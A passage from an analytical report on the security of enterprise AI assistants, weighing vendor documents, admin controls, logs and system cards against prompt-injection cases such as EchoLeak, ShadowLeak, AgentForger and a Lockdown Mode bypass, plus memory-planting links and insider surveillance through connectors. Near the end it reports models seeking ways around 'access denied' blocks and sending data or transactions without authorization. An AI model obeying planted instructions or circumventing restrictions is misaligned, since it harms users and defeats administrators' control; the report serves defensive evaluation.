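| History stored on employees' computers | Still true of local sessions, though Enterprise administrators can retrieve the history |
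| Access to sensitive local files | Still possible; companies can monitor which files Cowork opens |
| Prompt injection and mistakes by the agent | Anthropic cites training and filters, with no figures |
| One switch for the whole organization | Enterprise customers can set access by role |
| Research preview | Generally available since April 9 |

The biggest improvements were in administration. Syracuse had also mentioned reports of Cowork deleting files by accident, and the November page doesn't indicate how often that happens. An organization that had avoided Cowork only because of the logging warning could now reasonably turn it on, but it would have learned almost nothing new about how the agent behaves. A system card would now be more useful to it.

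A system card would also help buyers the warning didn't cover. A warning about "regulated workloads" gives no guidance to a design agency with no regulated data, but the agency could still lose a lot if an agent deleted a client's files or emailed a draft to a competitor. OpenAI's warning for Atlas, by contrast, was too broad. It covered so much ordinary work that many customers probably ignored it.

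The plain warning is better for an organization that has regulated data and is considering a new product, because it is quick to read and leads to a safe decision even if the reader knows nothing about AI. Test results matter more for everyone else, and for the same organization once the vendor removes the warning. A vendor can publish both, and OpenAI came fairly close to a good format with Atlas. It listed each missing control and told customers who needed formal assurances to wait until it documented them. It could have added the agent's resistance to prompt injection to that list and told customers to wait for a test result.

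## Do the documents cover misuse and the manipulation of users?

The documents on connectors and memory mostly cover protecting a customer's data from outsiders. They contain almost nothing about an employee who uses a connector to harm a colleague, or about an assistant that manipulates its user. OpenAI and Anthropic address some of this in their usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a product, and in their rules for app developers. Those rules are detailed, but neither company includes figures on how often people break them.

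The word "security" can refer to three different problems. An outsider might attack the customer, as in the message about the new hire. An employee authorized to use the assistant might use it against someone else. The assistant, or an app connected to it, might also influence the user, for instance by recommending a supplier that has secretly tampered with the assistant's memory. Encryption and sign-in controls help against the outsider but not against the employee or the biased recommendation.

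### An employee who misuses a connector

Suppose the new hire's manager wants a reason to dismiss her. He asks an assistant connected to the team's chat, calendar and shared files to list everything she has posted, the hours she keeps, and any hint that she is ill or looking for another job. He could have opened the same messages, calendar entries and files himself, so the connector's permissions work as intended. Reading months of messages would take him days, but the assistant can do it in minutes. A scheduled task could repeat the search every Friday, and the assistant could use its memory of his suspicions in the next report.

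Fraud and harassment could get easier in similar ways. An employee in accounts could have the assistant study how the finance director words payment requests, then write a fake one that mentions a real invoice. Someone with a grudge could use it to search years of a colleague's messages for the most embarrassing ones.

In its whitepaper, OpenAI repeatedly assures customers that ChatGPT can access only what the user is already allowed to see. That protects the new hire from colleagues who have no access to her files, but not from her manager. OpenAI comes closest to addressing this kind of misuse in its setup checklist, where it tells administrators to monitor for "policy misalignment or unexpected data access patterns", but a manager reading his own team's channel doesn't look unexpected.

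Audits are unlikely to help. A vendor can hardly promise that its customers' managers won't misuse its product, so a SOC 2 auditor would have no such commitment to test. An ISO 42001 assessment of foreseeable misuse could include this example, but the certificate wouldn't show whether it did.

### What the usage policies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit much of what the manager is doing. Customers may not monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization, nor may they infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI also bans harassment, fraud and impersonation, and requires human review before anyone automates a high-stakes action in employment.

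Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about the workplace. Customers may not track a person's communications or online activities without consent. If they use Claude to recommend a decision about a worker's performance or behavior, they must tell the worker that AI was involved and have a qualified person review the recommendation first. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and research that aren't the final recommendation, so the manager might claim that his Friday list was only background reading, but the ban on tracking without consent would still apply.

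However, consent is hard to judge from inside the product. Some employers have staff agree to monitoring of their work accounts, and Anthropic allows tracking that people have agreed to. But Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits monitoring "without notification or consent", which could mean that telling employees is enough. Claude can't normally see what the new hire agreed to. The company's administrator could find out, but OpenAI's connector guides, at least, don't suggest checking before enabling access to team chat.

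### Whether the logs would show it

If the manager used ChatGPT with a connector that OpenAI logs, an administrator who searched the logs could probably catch him. The entry for each request includes his email address, the connector's name and the request itself, such as the search terms. An administrator who counted the searches would notice dozens for one colleague's name.

Anthropic's Enterprise customers can feed Compliance API records, including chats and uploaded files, into security products they already own. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 such integrations in May, and the number has since passed 100.

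Some of these products are for data-loss prevention, which mainly means catching confidential material as it leaves the company, but in the manager's case nothing leaves. Neither OpenAI's whitepaper nor Anthropic's announcement suggests checking for repeated queries about one person, although this would be fairly simple. It would also be less intrusive than having a security team read everyone's chats, which may contain things employees would rather keep from their employer.

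### What the threat reports record

OpenAI also publishes threat reports, which are case studies of operations it has disrupted. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) has ten cases, including comment spamming and deceptive employment schemes. The October 2025 edition, which has the same title, describes a scam network that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and less prone to error. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that scammers were using ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded more like a native speaker's. The February cases also included a state-linked harassment effort, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*.

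OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a summary of the February cases, reports that malicious groups typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. This is good evidence that criminals misuse ChatGPT's writing. But a scammer can write a romantic message to a stranger without a connector, so the cases provide little evidence about what a dishonest employee might do with a connected mailbox.

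Misuse inside a company would also be harder for OpenAI to discover. OpenAI began one investigation, described in its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), after a lead from WhatsApp. An outside company is unlikely to notice a manager searching his own team's chat, so his employer would probably have to detect it.

Case studies can't show how common a kind of misuse is. OpenAI could make them more useful to administrators by reporting how many accounts it has acted against for misusing connectors and how many accounts use connectors in total.

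### Rules against promotion and misleading apps

App developers can influence users directly, because they write text that the model reads and sometimes design buttons that the user clicks. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set these limits, among others, for plugins in its public directory:

- They may not serve advertisements or exist mainly to advertise.
- They may not use misleading or copycat designs, or conceal what they do.
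- Their descriptions may not tell the model to prefer them over other plugins.
- Their tools may not have promotional names such as "best" or "pick_me".
- They may not track or profile users unless they disclose it, keep it narrow and give users control.

The rule about descriptions deals with a problem particular to assistants. The model chooses a tool partly by reading the tool developer's description, so a line such as "always use this for travel", which the user would never see, could lead it to choose one booking company over another.

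Anthropic has similar rules for its directory and explicitly bans sponsored content and paid product placements. It also prohibits connectors from querying Claude's memory, which should stop a developer from using a person's past chats to tailor a sales pitch.

Anthropic's initial check of connectors is light. The company says an automatic scan looks for policy violations, and by default the connector then appears in the directory with a "Community" label. Reviewers test each tool only if an automated assessment identifies the connector as especially useful and escalates it for a "Verified" label. Anthropic describes this as a functional test, which would show whether a tool works but might not reveal that its results favor the developer's own products. In its FAQ for partners, Anthropic says it has one review process for everyone and no preferred connectors, which is hard to reconcile with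 the two labels.

Anthropic also relies on developers to label their tools correctly. In Claude, a tool marked as read-only can run without asking the user each time. If a developer gives that label to a tool that sends messages, by mistake or on purpose, Claude might skip the approval step. The automatic scan may catch false labels, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it does.

OpenAI says that plugins with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may get better placement or "proactive suggestions", which presumably means that ChatGPT recommends them unprompted. This could help people find good tools, but a plugin might also score well on satisfaction by flattering its users. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would measure satisfaction or whether users would learn why a suggestion appeared.

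Neither company's rules include the number of apps it has rejected or removed. Custom connectors don't go through the directory. OpenAI applies its usage policies to them through its developer terms, but whoever creates the connector agrees to those terms. If an administrator connects ChatGPT to another company's server, the creator may be the administrator.

### Companies that plant recommendations

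A business can also try to influence an assistant without having an app. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies trying to add themselves to assistants' memories, often through buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". When a reader clicks one, her assistant opens with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favor the company weeks later, when she has forgotten clicking the button.

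Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. The companies behind them were all real businesses, from more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes ask the assistant to treat a website as an authority, but the most aggressive insert a complete sales pitch. Free tools can add such buttons to a website, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

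These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. The true number of companies is probably higher, because the researchers counted only links in email and many of these buttons are on web pages. The study is strong evidence that ordinary businesses consider this worth trying, but it doesn't establish how well it works.

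A successful attempt to plant a memory would be hard to notice. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, cites a report by the audience-research company SparkToro that AI brand recommendations already vary across nearly every query, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence of manipulation. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain its choice. That might reveal the planted memory, but a model can also give a plausible reason unrelated to it.

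Microsoft also lists "content separation" among its defenses, which means distinguishing the user's instructions from outside material. This may not work well against these links, because the prompt appears in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant could easily treat it as the user's own request.

Microsoft's advice to security teams is more practical. It includes searches for its Defender security product that look through emails, Teams messages and clicked links for prompts containing words such as "remember" and "trusted". The searches could miss prompts with different wording, and a match shows only that a link arrived or that someone clicked it. An administrator would then have to check the employee's saved memories. Even so, Microsoft's memory pages for administrators would be much better if they included these searches.

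### Whether general policies are enough

Vendors would probably reply that they handle misuse and persuasion through the model's training and their usage policies, so a connector or memory feature doesn't need its own account of them. This is a strong argument. A model that refuses to write a threat should refuse whether the victim's details came from a mailbox or the user typed them in. Customers can also follow one policy more easily than a dozen, and OpenAI moved to a single set of usage policies for all its products in October 2025. OpenAI's separate rules for ChatGPT agent prohibited impersonation, privacy violations and harassment, much as the general policy does.

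But the general policies barely mention these features. OpenAI's current policy doesn't discuss connectors or memory. Anthropic's policy holds users responsible for what their agents do through "tools, browsers, or connected systems", and its page of examples covers surveillance and phishing by agents. Neither the policy nor the page mentions memory.

Training is limited in a different way, because the model needs some sign that a request is harmful. A request to threaten someone usually contains one, but a request to summarize a colleague's recent posts looks like ordinary office work, and whether it is harmful depends on who is asking and why. The model can also only carry out that second request once someone has connected the team's chat, so a developer who tested the model without connectors would miss this risk.

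The policies cover planted recommendations even less well. Anthropic prohibits filling the sources that AI systems draw on with content that misrepresents its origin. That rule seems aimed at networks of fake websites, and a company promoting itself from its own site doesn't clearly break it. The policy also applies to people who submit inputs to Anthropic's products, but when a prompt arrives through a link, the employee who clicked the link is the one who submits it.

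Usage policies also can't do much about an assistant that praises a manager's bad plan because it remembers how proud she is of it, since the policies are rules for users and the manager hasn't broken any.

In the table below, "named" means at least one vendor mentions the risk in that type of document, and "tested" means a vendor describes checking for it.

| Document type | Outsider attacks the customer | Authorized user harms others | App or outside company steers the user | Assistant itself sways the user |
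|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust centers, SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates | Tested, mainly for break-ins | Absent, apart from ISO 42001's requirement to assess misuse | Absent | Absent |
| Connector and admin guides | Named; OpenAI mentions tests but gives no results | Absent | Named, for custom connectors | Absent |
| Memory pages | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Usage policies | Named | Named, with little about connectors and nothing about memory | Named, but a poor fit for planted memories | Absent |
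| App review rules | Named, as hidden instructions in apps | Named, as limits on what apps may do | Tested by automatic scan, with no published results | Absent |
| Threat reports and security research | Named | Named, with cases | Named, with a count of attempts | Outside their subject |

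## Do the documented admin controls work?

Some of the documented controls work, but only against particular attacks. A fixed rule, such as one that lets the assistant email only the company's own domain, can stop the leak an administrator had in mind without stopping a similar one. Human approval looks much weaker, because people caught fewer than one in seven dangerous requests in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. The admin guides contain no such measurements, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the controls' design and from flaws that security researchers have found.

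### Who gets a connector, and what it can do

Role-based access lets an administrator limit a connector to certain groups of employees. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees have the mail connector, a hostile message to any of the other 950 can't reach an assistant through the connector. The 50 are as exposed as before, and they may include the recruiters and salespeople who get the most mail from strangers.

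The administrator can also limit the assistant's actions, for example by letting it search mail but not send it, which removes one way for data to get out. This limit depends on OpenAI's software working correctly, but a company that uses Outlook can add a second barrier. Its Microsoft administrator grants ChatGPT permission to read or send mail, and OpenAI treats that permission and its own action settings as separate checks. Turning off sending in ChatGPT therefore doesn't withdraw Microsoft's permission to send. If the company withdraws that too, a fault in ChatGPT's settings won't by itself let a message out.

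These settings are easy to get wrong. If the administrator leaves the list of allowed account domains empty, employees can connect accounts from any domain, but an empty list of allowed shared drives blocks all shared drives. A plugin that contains only written instructions stays available to eligible employees once the administrator enables it for the workspace, even if their role shows it as "Disabled". OpenAI explains all this in its help article and recommends testing one permitted item and one restricted item after changing a content restriction. This test takes a few minutes and would catch many of these mistakes.

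### A worked example: mail to the company's own domain

Parameter constraints, which limit what the model may put into a request, are the most promising control for the mail attack. OpenAI also gives the model these rules in advance, so ChatGPT can explain to an employee why it can't write to a certain address.

Suppose the administrator allows outgoing mail only to the company's own domain. That stops the email to the outsider but doesn't block web requests or shared files. The hidden instructions could also tell the assistant to email a colleague in payroll and ask him to change the new hire's bank details. The rule permits that message because the colleague is inside the domain. He also has more reason to trust it than a stranger's email because it comes from a real employee's account.

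The size of the benefit depends on how attackers divide their efforts. The figures below rest on these assumptions, none of which is a measurement:

- The company's assistants read 2,000 hostile messages a month.
- Without the rule, 1% of those messages achieve their goal, whichever route they use.
- Of the 2,000, 60% try to email data outside, 25% try to send it out another way, and 15% try to send a harmful message to a colleague.
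- The rule has no bugs, and attackers don't change their methods.

| What the attacker wants | Hostile messages | Expected successes without the rule | Expected successes with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email data to an outsider | 1,200 | 12 | 0 |
| Send data out by a web request or shared file | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Send a harmful email to a colleague | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 2,000 | 20 | 8 |

The rule prevents 60% of the successful attacks, a large gain for a setting that has little downside. But the result is sensitive to the last assumption. If every attacker who would have used outgoing email switched to another route that worked equally well, the total would return to 20.

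Even if only 0.1% of attempts succeeded, the company would expect two successes a month without the rule and 0.8 with it. The rule would lower the chance of at least one success in a month from about 86% to 55%, which is still high if one success could expose a payroll file.

The administrator can reduce the remaining risk by adding the separate rule for file sharing. But no rule about recipients will stop the email to payroll unless she blocks sending altogether.

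### How carefully people approve requests

In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the email to payroll would probably trigger a request for approval. The best evidence on how people handle such requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, which can ask before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were approving 93% of requests, according to company data cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

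Most of these requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

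Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions instead of the user. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

Anthropic had a reason to publicize these results, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default. People might do better with email, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, and because an employee may find an email with a recipient's name on it easier to judge than a line of code. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, while the message to payroll could look like routine office business.

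If employees did no better than the testers, approval would stop 0.4 of the three harmful emails a month in the worked example, or about one every two and a half months. It might not stop any of the web requests, because the assistant may not need approval to open a page.

People seem to look harder at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but asking them fewer, larger questions could still improve their attention. It wouldn't solve prompt injection, because a plan that the employee approves before the assistant reads her mail can't include the attacker's step. A person or software would still have to compare each later action with the plan.

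Many users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. These findings support OpenAI's decision not to let employees in managed workspaces turn off approval permanently, and make the "Never ask" option for builders of workspace agents look riskier.

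The evidence for automated checks is better, though it comes mostly from coding. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among flagged sessions from real use, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may give Claude different work.

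Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both Anthropic's product and OpenAI's Codex with prompt injections. In Codex, auto-review cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from about 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since updated auto-review, but the test directly measured the safeguard's effect, and OpenAI did not include such a measurement when it launched ChatGPT Work.

In October, Anthropic announced it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It said its published data covers only Claude Code. A company that uses Claude with a mail connector therefore knows that auto mode's check performs well on dangerous commands, but not how often it would stop an email to payroll.

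### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's strictest control against data theft. OpenAI announced it for Enterprise and similar plans in February, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), and extended it to personal and ChatGPT Business accounts in June. It works mainly by blocking routes through which data could leave. ChatGPT reads only cached web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI also disables deep research and agent mode and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and cause a wrong answer, but they should have fewer ways to send data out.

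In the short post *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, explains why this design makes sense. To steal data, an attacker needs an assistant that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Lockdown Mode restricts the last of these with fixed rules instead of another AI model, which an attacker might also fool. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attackers. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, which supports his inference.

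Lockdown Mode gives an Enterprise customer less protection by default than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature, says that it doesn't automatically disable every connector in managed workspaces, so an employee in Lockdown Mode could still have an assistant that reads and sends mail. OpenAI leaves that choice to administrators and sorts connector actions into high and medium risk, with no low category. It advises against write actions unless an administrator can be sure that outsiders won't see the result, and that clearly rules out letting the assistant email any address. If mail can go only to trusted colleagues, the same action is medium risk. The domain rule and Lockdown Mode therefore work better together than separately.

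Lockdown Mode has other limits. It doesn't affect memory or Codex's network access. Employees on ChatGPT Business can turn it off for a single chat, and they are most likely to do so when it blocks something they want to do. The help page doesn't mention workspace agents or ChatGPT Work, so an administrator would have to ask OpenAI how Lockdown Mode affects them.

OpenAI introduced its "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time. They appear beside certain features, such as network access in Codex, with an explanation of what the feature changes, what risks it may add and when to use it. The labels don't block anything, and the announcement includes no data on whether they affect people's choices. But unlike OpenAI's 53-page whitepaper, they put a warning where the person making the decision will see it. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.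 It hasn't published a threshold, so administrators won't know what improved when a label disappears.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, ChatGPT's web code preview could open a window that the restrictions didn't cover. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attacker could have used this to steal chat data. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

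The bypass shows that a fixed rule blocks only the routes its designers thought of, and the "0" in the worked example holds only for those routes. The bypass doesn't undermine the basic design, and OpenAI warns customers that new techniques may defeat Lockdown Mode.

### What the known flaws reveal

Other flaws can be used to test the documents in a similar way. Some are older than the controls that might have stopped them, so the test for those is whether today's controls would have helped. For instance, OpenAI added parameter constraints to its whitepaper only in June 2026.

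In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could send one email that led Copilot to collect other company data and include it in a request the attacker could see, without the employee clicking anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world attack of this kind on a product in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

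Researchers also demonstrated two attacks on ChatGPT's connected data that year. OpenAI mentions one, AgentFlayer, in its whitepaper. The other, described in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, used a single email to make ChatGPT's deep research feature send data out of a connected Gmail account. Radware later found ZombieAgent, which exploited both memory and connectors and could maintain an attacker's access, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

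Zenity Labs found AgentForger, a ChatGPT flaw through which one click on a malicious link could create a workspace agent with an employee's access and with approval already switched off (The Hacker News, *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link*, 2026). The agent would then run every hour, receive instructions by email and send back the results.

In September, Check Point reported a flaw that let one ChatGPT account pass instructions to another through an internal OpenAI service. In its demonstration, ChatGPT read the victim's Gmail while answering an ordinary question, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reported that the only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice.

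| Flaw | Closest published control | Would it have helped? | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Role-based access | Only by reducing the number of employees exposed | Microsoft fixed its hosted service |
| AgentFlayer | Link blocking, approval and monitoring | Possibly, but OpenAI gives no success rate | OpenAI cites monitors and tools, without naming a specific fix |
| ShadowLeak | Limits on write actions; Lockdown Mode | Write limits wouldn't have helped, because the attack used only reading and browsing; Lockdown Mode would have, because it disables deep research | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 |
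| ZombieAgent | The memory switch | Probably in part, by making it harder for the attack to persist | OpenAI patched it in December 2025 |
| AgentForger | Approval; limits on who can build agents; the domain rule | Approval wouldn't have helped, because the attack turned it off; the other two probably would have | OpenAI fixed it by June 8, 2026 |
| Cross-account flaw | The "Always ask" setting | Perhaps, if the employee had questioned an unexpected request to read her mail | OpenAI retired the internal service |

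Most of the protection came from repairs that Microsoft and OpenAI made on their own servers, so administrators had nothing to install. This is a good reason to choose a vendor with a strong security program, and it gives trust centers and audits some indirect value.

But vendors can take months to fix a flaw after learning of it. Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Microsoft took longer with CoSnitch, a set of flaws that mainly affected the personal version of Copilot. It learned of the flaws in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. It applied fixes on August 18, 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo*. During those eight months, customers had only their own settings to protect them, and most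 would not have known they needed protection.

Fixing one flaw also doesn't rule out another like it. A year after EchoLeak, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* that the security company Varonis had combined three bugs into SearchLeak, a one-click attack that steals data from the same product.

AgentForger is the strongest evidence against relying on approval settings that a builder can change. The attack could select "Never ask" just as an employee could, so it didn't have to trick anyone into approving an action. OpenAI could prevent this by letting administrators lock the setting. A company can already limit who may build agents, and this case is a good reason to keep that group small.

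These cases can't show how common successful attacks are, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and rarely count the ones that failed. They are more useful for comparing controls. Closing a route or removing a feature would have helped more reliably than asking the employee.

### Why logs usually arrive too late

OpenAI's log entries can take half an hour to appear. If the assistant sent out the new hire's address, even a security team that read every entry immediately would find out only after the message had gone.

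Logs can prevent a repeat, however. The agent in AgentForger would have run every hour, so an alert after the first run might have let someone disable it before the second. To send that alert, the company would need software that continuously checks the logs for problems, such as a new agent with approval turned off.

OpenAI's logs matter more when customers' own security tools can't detect an attack. In ShadowLeak, the data left directly from OpenAI's cloud, where the customer's network monitoring couldn't detect it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. OpenAI's connector log could have shown the mailbox search, but it records requests to connectors, so it might not include the web request that carried the data out. For background tasks, the log entry may also lack a conversation number, which would make it harder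 to identify the task that started the search.

OpenAI keeps log files for only 30 days, so a company that discovers an attack late may no longer be able to get the logs from when it happened. If the attack happened on March 1 and the company discovered it on April 15, the files from the first two weeks of March would be permanently lost unless the company had saved its own copies. OpenAI sensibly tells customers in its whitepaper to set up log export before they roll out connectors.

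Anthropic's Enterprise customers who connect a monitoring product late may still get records of earlier activity. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* includes a claim by the security company Forcepoint that its product imports past Claude activity as soon as a customer connects it. Companies that build their own software on Anthropic's platform, however, can't retrieve conversation content through the Compliance API.

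Several vendors listed on Anthropic's page say their products detect prompt injection, but the page gives no detection rates. Some also promise to enforce policies in real time, while Nightfall AI describes its integration as "monitor-only", so buyers need to check whether a product can block an action or only report it.

Even a late record can help the person whose data leaked. If the company saved its logs, it can look for the search that found the new hire's address, work out what else the assistant opened, and warn her.

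## Do system cards and transparency notes supply what is missing?

System cards supply many of the test results that admin documents leave out. In September 2026, OpenAI published something close to a feature risk report for an always-on agent called dots, as an appendix to a model's system card. But most cards are about models, and a model that resists every attack in one product can fail often in another.

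### The case for testing the model once

A vendor could argue that a new feature doesn't need its own tests because the model's tests already cover it. In the mail attack, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the hidden instructions. If it has learned to ignore instructions in anything a tool returns, it matters little whether the tool is a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser. The vendor could then test the model with many tools, publish the results in its system card, and give administrators only operating instructions for each connector.

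This would also save a lot of work, and the cards stay up to date with the models. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it publishes a card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months.

OpenAI's own tests seem to support the argument. Its system cards used to include a prompt-injection test called "Connectors". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired the test because recent models had saturated it, meaning they scored too close to perfect for it to be useful.

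However, the test was easy. The version in the GPT-5.5 card used attacks OpenAI already knew about, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got a perfect score on the test, according to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products. But TechRepublic reported that when OpenAI attacked Sol with a model trained to find new weaknesses, 3.77% of the hidden instructions worked. A customer who saw only the connector score would have thought that such attacks no longer worked.

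### Prompt-injection results in recent cards

The Astra card, first published on September 3, 2026, contains the results below. OpenAI reports some of them as the share of attacks the model resisted, so those are converted here to attack success rates.

| Test | Attacker and number of tries | Safeguards around the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in outside content | GPT-Red; average per query | Not stated | 0.21% (Sol: 3.77%) |
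| Users trying to override higher-priority instructions | GPT-Red | Not stated | 0.01% |
| Coding, computer use and other tools | 1,810 attacks from the testing company Gray Swan; 15 tries per scenario | On | 8.5% (Sol: 27.0%) |
| dots, with many hostile emails | GPT-Red; 16,600 emails over 100 runs | Confirmation policy; others not stated | 0% |
| dots, with one email refined repeatedly | GPT-Red; 2,638 tries in 100 chains | Confirmation policy; others not stated | 0% |
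| dots, in realistic office work | Human testers; number of tries not given | Confirmation policy, revised during testing | No rate given; some weaknesses found |

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train the models it sells, so Astra may be unusually good at resisting the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It doesn't mention doing the same for prompt injection.

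That makes Gray Swan's result more informative, because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. Its rate is also about 40 times the one in the first row. Much of the gap may come from the number of tries, and an attacker who can send unlimited emails could realistically make fifteen.

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. According to the *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran its coding and computer-use agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

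Opus 5 resisted prompt injection well in two tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its results on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% with fifteen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios in a separate test of browser agents.

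Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% should not be compared directly, even though they come from the same tester, because the two companies' cards report different rates for the same model. On Gray Swan's attacks after fifteen tries, GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The companies probably used different sets of attacks, or different versions or settings of Sol. Opus 5 still looks stronger after a rough adjustment, since its rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's card and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's.

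### Tests in workplace apps

The Astra card also reports tests in which nobody attacks the agent. OpenAI put its models into realistic apps for email, messaging, sales and project management, and gave them ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It counted how often something went wrong with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user.

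| Unintended outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The connector documents lack this kind of comparison, with the confirmation policy on and off. The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. It didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all, which matters to an administrator relying on confirmation to prevent them. The tests are deliberately hard, so the rates are higher than a company should expect in normal use. They also measure the effect of instructions to the model, so they don't show how much protection OpenAI's admin settings, such as "Always ask",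 would add.

OpenAI says in the appendix on dots that it originally designed a harder version of these tests for ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work launched in July with GPT-5.6, apparently without its own card, so customers had to wait eight weeks for a different model's card to learn how GPT-5.6 behaved in such tests.

OpenAI also tested what a model does after a warning or an "access denied" error, which matters for administrators who block certain actions. Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes cases, tested without the product's other controls. But if the domain rule stops an assistant from emailing a file, the assistant might try to share it instead.

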